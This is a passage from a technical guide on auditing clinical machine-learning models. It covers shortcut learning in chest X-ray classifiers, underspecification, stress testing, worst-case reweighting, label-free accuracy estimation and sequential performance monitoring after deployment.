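The age of the training data probably does not explain the difference between Epic's first version and Sepsis Watch, because both models were trained on records that ended in 2015. Their designs may have contributed. Epic's was a fairly simple regression that used antibiotics as an input, while Sepsis Watch is a neural network that follows a patient's measurements over time.

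But the definition of sepsis and the choice of patients could account for much of the gap on their own. In Massachusetts, changing the definition moved the AUROC by 0.09, and restricting the test to patients admitted through the emergency department lowered it by 0.14. The Michigan test used hospitalized patients and a definition that differed from Epic's, whereas the Ohio test used all emergency patients and a definition developed alongside the model. The difference between 0.92 and 0.63 is therefore not evidence that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model by close to that amount.

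Valan and colleagues did not compare the two models directly because they would have needed further contracts to get access to Epic's. A hospital that can license both could find out which works better for its own patients. It would run them silently at the same time, on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same rule for missing scores. It would then set each model's cut-off to produce a number of alarms the staff can handle, say 20 a day, and count how many cases each model flags before a doctor identifies them.

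## Testing conditions for which no data exist yet

A hospital that opens next year has no patients to test the pneumonia model on, and a scanner installed last week may have produced images but no confirmed diagnoses. For such conditions, an auditor has to rely on stress tests, which use existing data to represent one particular change. To choose a useful stress test, the auditor needs some idea of what the model relies on. Two studies of chest X-rays show how to find this out.

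### A pneumonia model that could tell hospitals apart

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested each network on held-out images from both sources and on images from a group of hospitals in Indiana, which they had not used for training. The table lists the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

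| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The third model has an AUROC of 0.931 on the ordinary held-out test, but only 0.733 among NIH patients and 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients. The overall score is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the images with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ignores the patient's lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would correctly order about 73% of pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. It would tie on another 25%, so its AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this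 rule.

A network trained to recognise the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient revealed the hospital, but so did most other parts of the image.

To test whether the pneumonia models exploited this, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were split between the two hospitals.

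| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on held-out images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the models scored higher on the held-out test and lower on the Indiana data. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise in the held-out scores is clear.

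The model trained on both hospitals ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital. The fall in AUROC from 0.931 to 0.815 in the first table was not a loss of skill, because the 0.931 had never measured the model's skill at finding pneumonia. An auditor could discover this without any Indiana data by calculating AUROC separately for each training hospital.

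Training on a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays of inpatients from those of emergency patients without error, partly because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients. The auditor should therefore also calculate AUROC separately for each department and scanner type.

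### COVID-19 models that relied on markings

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. The images of infected patients often came from one source and those of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and tested them on other data.

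DeGrave and colleagues trained models on two data sets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 images, taken from publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH images of other patients. The second seemed more favourable because all its images came from one region of Spain, though from two collections. Models trained on either data set had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same set, but averaged 0.70 and 0.76 on the other set. Simpler models also performed worse on the other set. The drop persisted when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differing case definitions probably do not explain it.

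They looked for the cause in three steps:

1. They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers that show which side of the body is which.
2. They trained other networks to make images of uninfected patients resemble those of COVID-19 patients, and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers.
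3. They edited images by hand. When they swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's image, the model's estimate for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about four in 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more.

The third step is the most convincing, because it changes one thing and measures the effect. But the 50% figure comes from one image, so we can't estimate from it how often markers determine a prediction.

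DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model relying on a shortcut can still pass external validation. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both data sets. If more men than women have COVID-19 at every hospital, a model can beat chance everywhere partly by recognising men. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a model meant to diagnose a collapsed lung may instead learn to detect the chest tube doctors use to treat it. The model could do well at any hospital whose images include treated patients, but miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. An auditor should test such a model separately on patients without a tube, even if it has passed at a new hospital.

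Software can do part of this search. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. Detectors for image sharpness and contrast could separate COVID-19 images from others in a widely used public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts for which nobody has built a detector.

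### Equally good models that fail differently

When the data allow both a shortcut and a sound rule, chance may decide which one a model learns. Training usually involves random choices, such as a network's starting values and the order of the training cases, which are determined by a number called the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. These models may still behave differently in use.

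In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers of the same design, ResNet-50, on the same ImageNet data with different seeds.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such models will typically differ by about half a point on the ordinary images and by about 11 points on the pixelated ones. A developer who looked only at the ordinary score could not tell which models were more accurate on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in models for diabetic eye disease, whose accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

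A stress test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the developers of the pneumonia model retrain it on the same records with another seed, the auditor has to repeat the stress tests, even if the held-out AUROC is still 0.88. Auditors often cannot stress test the models in published research. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that researchers tend to share directions for building a model instead of the trained model, and that the same directions can produce a range of models.

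The effect was small in most of the WILDS data sets. But an auditor can't know beforehand whether a model will be an exception, and rerunning a stress test on a finished model usually takes little effort.

### Altering the inputs

The simplest stress test changes the inputs of labelled cases and keeps their outcomes:

1. List the changes that the claim covers, such as a new laboratory analyser, a missing measurement or a blurred image.
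2. Find a realistic size for each change, for instance by measuring the same blood samples on the old and new analysers.
3. Apply the change to the test cases, and check that it would not alter the true outcome.
4. Run the frozen model on the original and altered cases, and compare the difference with the tolerance.

*CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical image models, applies blur, compression, lower contrast, noise and cropping, each at three severities. It ties the random noise to each image's identifier, so every model receives the same altered image. These alterations represent poorer image quality but, as the paper points out, not different anatomy, diseases or populations.

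Altering the test data can also break a suspected shortcut. In the two-feature example, the auditor could randomly reassign the X-ray orders among the test patients. The accuracy of "follow B" would then fall as far as it does at the hospital with the rota, while the accuracy of "follow A" would not change. This test needs no data from the new hospital, but someone must first suspect that the model relies on the X-ray orders.

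The size of a change matters as much as its kind. Researchers often search for the smallest change that reverses a prediction, as an attacker might. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this distance is not a valid measure of robustness to ordinary errors. They propose estimating how likely a realistic error e is to change the prediction for a case x:

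P = Pr( f(x + e) ≠ f(x) )

The auditor describes the likely measurement errors as a probability distribution, draws many errors from it and counts how often the prediction changes. Suppose a model flags two patients. The first would lose the flag if the thermometer read at least 0.5 °C too low, and the second would lose it if the oximeter read at least one percentage point too high. If the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C and the oximeter's have one of 2 percentage points, the first patient loses the flag about 0.6% of the time and the second about 31% of the time. Sampling becomes impractical for models with very many inputs, such as those that take images.

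### Leaving out hospitals or years

Developers who have data from several hospitals can imitate a move to a new one by training a model on all but one hospital, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital. Unlike artificial alterations, this tests the model on real differences between those hospitals, including ones nobody thought of.

Testing on each hospital in turn, with a model trained on the others, can't represent a difference that none of the hospitals has. If they all order X-rays on suspicion of pneumonia, leaving one out will not show what happens at a hospital that orders them on a rota. The procedure also tests several models that the developers will not release. The final model normally trains on all the hospitals, leaving none to test it on, and because of underspecification it may behave differently from the models that were tested. Developers who want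 evidence about the released model have to keep one hospital out permanently and accept a smaller training set.

A model's poor result at a left-out hospital may be due to only some of the patients there. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) left out each hospital in turn and measured how much its patients differed from those in the development data. In every case, the prediction error rose with this difference. Four of the hospitals showed a gap between internal and external performance. If unusual patients cause most of such a gap, the model may still work well for the rest, although people often take the gap as a sign that a model is unsuitable elsewhere.

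The same method works for time, except that the test period should come after the training period, as deployment will. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, examined a COVID-19 model at a single institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on held-out patients from a data set that ended in February 2021, but 0.67 on a second data set that ran until January 2022. The two periods overlap by almost 11 months, so time may not be the only cause of the difference. A cleaner test would include only patients who arrived after the last training case.

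### Reweighting existing cases towards the worst

An auditor can use a single data set to work out how high the error rate could be if patients on whom the model does badly became more common. The pneumonia model was wrong for 80 of 1,000 test patients, or 8%. The worst possible group of 200 patients, a fifth of the total, includes all 80 errors and has an error rate of 40%. In general, if the overall error rate is R, the error rate in a share ρ of the cases can be as high as R/ρ, up to a maximum of 100%.

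This calculation gives 40% for every model with an error of 8%, so it adds nothing to the original test score. The result becomes useful if the auditor limits which properties of the patients may change. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, do this in five steps:

1. Name the variables W that may change and the variables Z whose distribution must stay the same.
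2. Choose the share ρ of cases to keep. A smaller share represents a more extreme change.
3. Estimate the average loss μ(W, Z) for each combination of these variables.
4. For each value of Z, keep the share ρ of cases with the highest estimated loss.
5. Calculate the average loss of the cases kept.

As a formula, the worst-case risk is

R_ρ = max over h of (1/ρ) · E[ h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z) ], with E[ h(W, Z) | Z ] = ρ

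where h, between 0 and 1, is the proportion of cases with given values of W and Z that the auditor keeps. The condition on the right keeps the distribution of Z unchanged.

Suppose the pneumonia model's error depends on the patient's age and on whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test. The numbers are invented.

| Age | Blood test | Share of patients | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | Ordered | 60% | 5% |
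| Under 80 | Not ordered | 20% | 9% |
| 80 or over | Ordered | 15% | 15% |
| 80 or over | Not ordered | 5% | 19% |

The overall error is again 8%. If both age and testing may change, the worst fifth consists of all the older patients, and its error is 16%. If only testing may change, the auditor must keep the two age groups in their original proportions. The worst fifth then contains only patients without the test, as in a hospital with the same age mix that never orders it, and its error is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 19% = 11%. A hospital that can accept an error of 12% could therefore tolerate any change in testing, but not a population of only older patients.

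The 11% figure depends on the assumption that patients without the test would be like those in the table. At the first hospital, doctors may skip the test mainly for patients who look well. At a hospital that tests nobody, the untested patients would also include very sick ones, and the error could be quite different. Z therefore has to contain the information doctors use to decide whom to test.

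Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their method on a sepsis model at two hospitals with similar patients. Doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at the second. Using data from the first hospital only, the researchers let test ordering change while holding demographics and disease status fixed. The worst 39% of cases had an ordering rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on them roughly matched its real accuracy at the second hospital. The match is encouraging, but it is one comparison within one hospital network. The method estimates a worst case, and the model could easily have been more accurate at a hospital with the same ordering rate.

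Like ordinary reweighting, the method can't cover kinds of cases missing from the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department data cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care. The method also becomes imprecise when ρ is very small.

### How well stress tests predict real drops

The best recent evidence comes from Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners or from patients of one sex, then measured the real change in performance on X-rays from the other manufacturer or sex. They compared this change with the predictions of two kinds of stress test. The first simply altered the brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur of the images. The second used a generative model to redraw a patient's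 X-ray as if it came from the other manufacturer's scanner or from a patient of the other sex, while largely preserving the anatomy.

| Real change | Correlation with the predictions from redrawn images | Correlation with the best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Both at once | 0.95 | 0.44 |

The simple alterations were stronger than the ones developers typically use in training, but they still underestimated the large drop in performance from one scanner change. They also did not predict that the opposite change would improve performance.

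The correlation of 0.93 probably overstates how well the redrawn images compare models. It pools 18 classifiers, nine for each direction of the scanner change. One direction lowered performance and the other raised it, so a test that only distinguished the two directions would still have a high correlation. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A test that separated the two directions perfectly but ranked the nine classifiers within each at random would have a τ of about 0.53, and the observed value was 0.49. The redrawn images therefore predicted which scanner change would lower performance, but there is little sign they predicted which classifier would withstand it best. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, which suggests some ability to rank the classifiers as well.

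On mammograms, the redrawn images predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but understated its size. The method also needs images from the new scanner, though not their diagnoses, to train the generative model, so it could be used for a recently installed scanner but not for one that has produced no images.

Artificial changes to test data can even make a model look better than it is. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) tested a model for detecting signs of stroke in CT images. On unaltered images from an outside data set, its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers added noise to imitate a lower radiation dose, the AUROC rose to between 0.64 and 0.75. They warn against interpreting this as a benefit of a lower dose, since it shows only how sensitive the model is to the form of its input. An auditor who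 had tested the model only on the noisy images might have concluded that it worked moderately well.

Results from other fields are more favourable. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that simulated environments can reproduce many of the performance trends seen in real tests. A simulation that correctly shows a detector doing worse in fog than in rain is useful for finding weak points, even if it gets the size of the difference wrong.

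In all these comparisons, the researchers chose in advance which changes to test. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most such studies list the possible failures at the design stage, and proposes testing the shifts that occur in use instead. For example, a pneumonia model could pass every test of noise, missing values and winter prevalence, then fail because the hospital changes who may order an X-ray.

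Passing a known stress test also becomes less informative once developers train for it. Stammel and colleagues note that the usual brightness and contrast tests resemble the altered images developers already add to their training data, so the tests can overestimate robustness. Training on altered images is a sensible way to improve a model, but the auditor should then keep some other realistic alterations secret and use them only to test the version meant for release. If the developers see the results and revise the model, the next audit will need new alterations.

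## Checking a model in use when outcomes arrive late

The claim for the pneumonia model covers one winter and one summer at each hospital. By the following winter, a hospital may have a new laboratory, new triage rules or patients with a virus that did not exist during the test, and the old results cannot show whether the model still works. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore describe auditing as continuous monitoring, in which the auditor keeps estimating the risk that a deployed system violates its stated limits, even though the true outcomes may come late or never.

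Late outcomes make it hard for the hospital to repeat its external validation every month. X-ray confirmation of pneumonia can take up to 48 hours, and following up unflagged patients can take weeks. A lender may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted. Many organisations therefore monitor the model's inputs, which are available at once, and treat a change in them as a warning.

### Why a change in the inputs is a poor alarm

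With enough data, a statistical test will detect changes that make no practical difference. Suppose the share of patients over eighty rises from 10% to 11%, and the hospital compares 20,000 old records with 20,000 new ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one in a thousand comparisons, so the test flags the change. But if the model errs on 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones, its overall error has risen only from 6.0% to 6.1%.

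Large shifts can be harmless too. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that classifies tissue images by comparing them with short descriptions such as "a tumor patch". They used the tumour images from WILDS, with three hospitals that had the same type of scanner as the reference and two others, each with a different scanner, as the new sites. The table gives distances as multiples of the variation between ordinary batches from the reference hospitals.

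| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance between old and new inputs | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between features | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in the model's confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

An alarm based on the inputs would have gone off at both sites, and one measure would have given a stronger signal at the site where the model's performance improved slightly. Site 5 is also the hospital where the standard WILDS model lost 22.9 points of accuracy. Because performance on the same images dropped for one model but not another, no measure of the images alone could have predicted both results correctly.

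The last row is more encouraging. Guan and Zhou measured confidence as twice the average distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, a measure that needs no outcomes. Confidence fell where performance fell and rose where performance rose. They repeated the comparison on 20 batches from each site, but all the batches at a site share its scanner and staining, so they count as only two cases.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, made a larger comparison with prior-fitted networks, which are foundation models for tables. Developers train such a network once, on millions of synthetic data sets. It can then use a table of labelled cases to predict the outcomes of new cases without further training. Nguyen and colleagues tested two of these networks, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 data sets with a shift. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points,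 and by this definition seven of the shifts were harmful and seven harmless.

They compared 15 existing detectors with a new one, CALD, which works as follows:

1. Take some labelled reference cases and a batch of new, unlabelled ones, and record the network's predictions for the new batch.
2. Briefly retrain the network's final layers with two aims: to stay right on the reference cases and to reverse the recorded predictions on the new ones.
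3. Measure the loss on the reference cases. If the new cases resemble them, the two aims conflict and the loss stays high. If the new cases are very different, the network can meet both aims and the loss is lower.
4. Raise an alarm if the loss is lower than in 95% of earlier runs with ordinary batches.

The table shows averages over the seven data sets of each kind. Each detector was set to give a false alarm on about 5% of batches with no shift.

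| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, a distance between old and new inputs | 94% | 17% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |
| The network's confidence in its preferred answer | 95% | 45% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

MMD catches nearly every harmful shift mainly because it raises an alarm at nearly every shift. In one income data set, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors still raised an alarm almost every time. CALD raised no alarm there. But on average CALD beats plain confidence only on harmless shifts, and its advantage is clear only with TabICL.

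Nguyen and colleagues also explain why no monitor of the inputs can track harm perfectly. Accuracy falls only if a shift moves cases into regions where the model errs, but the monitor also reacts to movement elsewhere. Whether a shift counts as harmful also depends on how large a drop in accuracy the user will tolerate. CALD nearly always raised an alarm on a bank marketing dataset where accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Those alarms count as false at the tolerance used here, but a user with a tolerance of 3 points would have wanted them.

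### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A hospital would rather have an estimate of the error rate than an alarm. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a simple one called average thresholded confidence:

1. Run the model on labelled cases from the old setting that played no part in its training. Record its error rate and its confidence in each prediction.
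2. Find the threshold t at which the share of cases with confidence below t equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on unlabelled cases from the new setting.
4. Report the share of these cases with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

As a formula, with s(x) for the model's confidence on input x, the threshold satisfies

Pr_old( s(X) < t ) = error rate in the old setting

and the estimate is Pr_new( s(X) < t ). The cases below the threshold need not be the ones that the model gets wrong. Only the two totals have to match, and the method assumes that they will still match in the new setting.

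An invented example shows how this can fail. A model misclassifies 2% of patients without pneumonia and 40% of patients with it. In the old data, 100 of the 2,000 patients (5%) had pneumonia, so the model made 38 + 40 = 78 errors, or 3.9%. The threshold must therefore be set so that 78 patients fall below it. Suppose 57 of them do not have pneumonia and 21 do. In winter, prevalence rises to 20% and nothing else changes.

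| | Without pneumonia | With pneumonia | All patients, 5% prevalence | All patients, 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Confidence below t | 3% | 21% | 3.9% | 6.6% |

The estimate rises from 3.9% to 6.6%, which correctly indicates a deterioration but captures only about half of it. The model is often wrong with high confidence about patients with pneumonia, who were too rare in the old data to affect the threshold much. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, criticize the use of a single threshold for all classes on the same grounds and propose a more flexible estimator. On shifted Amazon reviews, its accuracy estimates were off by about 1 point, compared with almost 6 for average thresholded confidence. On artificially degraded images, average thresholded confidence was more accurate.

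Garg and colleagues found that their method's estimates were usually much closer to the model's actual accuracy than those from averaging its confidence. The table shows the average size of the error, in percentage points of accuracy, for models calibrated on old data.

| New data | Averaging the confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from later years and other regions | 12.8 | 2.7 |
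| Amazon reviews by other users | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Animals of kinds absent from training | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects of kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes are the same but contain new subtypes, as if the class "dog" included only breeds the model had never seen. An estimate that is typically off by 11 or 18 points is useless for enforcing a tolerance of 5 points. A hospital whose patients have a disease unfamiliar to the model faces much the same problem.

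Every method of estimating accuracy without outcomes needs an assumption about how the new setting differs from the old. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, one can determine accuracy in the new setting only if the assumptions about the shift determine how outcomes relate to inputs there. Suppose a model flags every patient with a certain finding for pneumonia. In the old data, half the patients had pneumonia, and the finding occurred in 90% of them and in 30% of the others, so the model's error was 20%. In the new, unlabelled data, the share of patients with the finding has dropped from 60% to 42%.

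| Assumption | Implied prevalence | Implied error |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: the finding is as common as before among the sick and among the healthy | 20% | 26% |
| Covariate shift: patients with the finding are as likely to be sick as before | 39% | 18% |

The same unlabelled records are consistent with the model performing either worse or better. As in the two-feature example, an auditor can determine which only from outcomes.

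### How the estimates compare on many shifts

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 data sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each method and data set, they ranked the models by the method's score and by true accuracy, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They called a method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| New data | Effective methods, of 10 | Correlation for average thresholded confidence |
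|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 9 | 0.95 |
| New ImageNet photographs | 5 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images | 4 | 0.96 |
| Animals photographed by new cameras | 0 | 0.67 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 2 | 0.30 |
| Chest X-rays, worst subgroup of patients | 1 | 0.05 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on artificial damage, on which earlier studies mostly tested them, but generally fail on natural shifts. This slightly understates how well the best methods did. Average thresholded confidence was effective on 19 of the 29 data sets, and a method based on how often different models agree was effective on 20. But both failed on the tumour images and the chest X-rays, which are the data most like a hospital's.

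The methods performed poorly on all three data sets that test a model on its worst subgroup. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can predict with high confidence that a blond man isn't blond. A method that relies on confidence then counts such errors as correct predictions. The failure did not occur when the researchers applied five of the methods to one class at a time, without such a shortcut.

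The tumour result also bears on Guan and Zhou's indicator, because with two classes a change in the indicator is exactly twice the change in average confidence. Yu and colleagues tested the change in average confidence on the same 85,054 images from site 5. Across 90 models, its correlation with accuracy was −0.51, so models that seemed better by this measure tended to be less accurate. This doesn't contradict Guan and Zhou's result, because they followed one model across sites, while Yu and colleagues compared many models at one site. ODP-Bench therefore gives only indirect evidence for a hospital monitoring a single model, but it does show that confidence can't be trusted without some outcomes to check it against.

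### A broken data feed can look like a new population

The inputs that a model receives can change because the people change or because the computer system records them differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows how badly an estimate can go wrong if it assumes one cause and the other is at work. The study used a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Its measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

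F1 = 2 · precision · sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The researchers created three situations. In the first, they included more customers who listened little. In the second, they simulated a failed join, in which the system cannot match half of the customers to their listening records and enters zero activity for them. The third combined both changes. They then estimated the F1 score without the new outcomes, using reweighting and optimal transport. Reweighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones. Optimal transport pairs old and new customers so that the total difference between their records is as small as possible, then assumes that each new customer has the same outcome as the old customer they are paired with.

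| What changed | Error if one assumes no change in F1 | Error of reweighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A data join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

After the failed join, reweighting gives more weight to old customers with zero activity, who had really stopped listening and often cancelled. But many of the new customers recorded as inactive still listen every day. Optimal transport works here because it assumes that only the recording has changed. It fails when behaviour changes, because customers who listen less are more likely to cancel than the old customers they are matched with. When both changes occurred, assuming an unchanged score was more accurate than either method.

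The study proposes using the records that many data systems keep of whether a join succeeded, how old a stored value is and which software version produced it. If 30% of joins have started to fail, the developers can blank the same fields for 30% of the old labelled customers, reweight these customers using only fields that the fault did not affect, and run the model on them. For missing data in the streaming case, the average error in estimated F1 was 0.07 with this method, compared with 0.10 for reweighting, 0.11 for assuming no change and 0.16 for optimal transport.

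These results depend on favourable conditions, since the researchers introduced the faults themselves and specified in the method's inputs which ones were present. In a twelve-week illustration where outcomes arrived 37 days late, the method missed a sharp deterioration in the model's performance in week 8. The share of customers who cancelled had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons that could not be identified from the available data.

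### Testing again and again as outcomes arrive

Once outcomes start to arrive, the hospital can measure the error directly, but it must not treat each week's test as if it were the only one. Suppose it tests every week whether performance has dropped, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

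1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

If each test also includes all the earlier patients, this figure is too high because the tests are not independent, but the chance of a false alarm during the year is still far above 5%. The hospital could lower the significance level of each weekly test to 5%/52, or about 0.1%. That keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%, but only for the first year of tests, and it makes real drops in performance harder to detect.

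Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use a sequential test, which the hospital can check after every patient for as long as it likes:

1. Choose a tolerance ε and a total risk of false alarm δ, such as 5%.
2. From the old labelled cases, calculate an upper bound U on the model's original risk, which fails with probability at most δ/2.
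3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound Lₜ on the risk in use. The probability that this bound is ever too high, at any time, must be at most δ/2.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as Lₜ > U + ε.

If the risk has not risen by more than ε, the chance that the procedure ever gives an alarm is at most δ. Shifts that improve performance or leave it unchanged are not meant to trigger an alarm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits and set the tolerated rise in error at 10 percentage points. Of the alterations shown, only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the mildest to a person.

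Unusually, the bound holds at all times at once. One way to construct it is to treat monitoring as a bet. Suppose U + ε is 10%. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1, doubles it whenever the model is wrong and multiplies it by 8/9 whenever the model is right. If the error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the game is fair. If the error rate is lower, the hospital loses on average. In a fair or losing game, the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the game lasts. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at 40 with at most a 2.5% risk of a false alarm. If the true error rate is 20%, the stake reaches 40 after roughly 90 patients on average.

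A long period of good performance makes a later decline slower to detect, because it reduces the stake to almost nothing. An average over all patients since release also responds slowly. If the error is 8% for 10,000 patients and then jumps to 20%, the overall average passes 13% only after about 7,100 more patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, which is at least 100 weeks with weekly steps and δ = 1%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a related method whose expected detection delay is shorter for more harmful changes.

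Late outcomes delay these alarms but do not invalidate them, as long as the delay is unrelated to whether the model was wrong. In a hospital, the two are often related. An X-ray confirms a flagged patient's pneumonia within two days, whereas a missed case may surface only when the patient returns two weeks later. If the monitor uses outcomes as they arrive, the most recent patients will always seem to include few missed cases. The hospital should wait until the follow-up period has ended for everyone who arrived on a given day, then add all of that day's patients to the monitor at once. It can shorten the wait by following up a small random sample quickly.

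### When the model changes the outcomes

So far, the changes have come from outside. But a model in use influences decisions, and these can change the cases it meets later. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, define the performative risk of a model with parameters θ as its expected loss on the distribution that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z = (X, Y) drawn from D(θ)

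The ordinary risk is defined over a fixed distribution. Here the distribution D(θ) depends on the model, so a developer who changes the model also changes the data.

One of their examples can be restated for loans. Suppose that 70% of a risky group of borrowers and 30% of a safer group would default if the bank's prediction had no effect. The bank charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, which makes default more likely. For every 10 points by which a prediction exceeds 50%, the true default rate rises by 2.5 points, and for every 10 points below 50%, it falls by 2.5 points. The bank predicts 70% for the risky group and sees 75% default. It retrains the model to predict 75% and sees 76.25%. After the next retraining it sees 76.6%, and with further retraining the rate settles at about 76.7%. The model is then performatively stable, which means that retraining it on the data it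 produces gives the same model again.

A stable model may not have the lowest performative risk. In the loan example, the stable model's expected squared error is 0.179. A model that predicts a 90% chance of default for the risky group, of whom 80% then default, has a lower error of 0.170, because its exaggerated predictions push borrowers towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model's performative risk can be far from the minimum, and propose ways to minimise that risk directly. Neither model in the loan example is good for the bank's customers, so here, as with self-fulfilling predictions, a low error is no evidence that a model does good.

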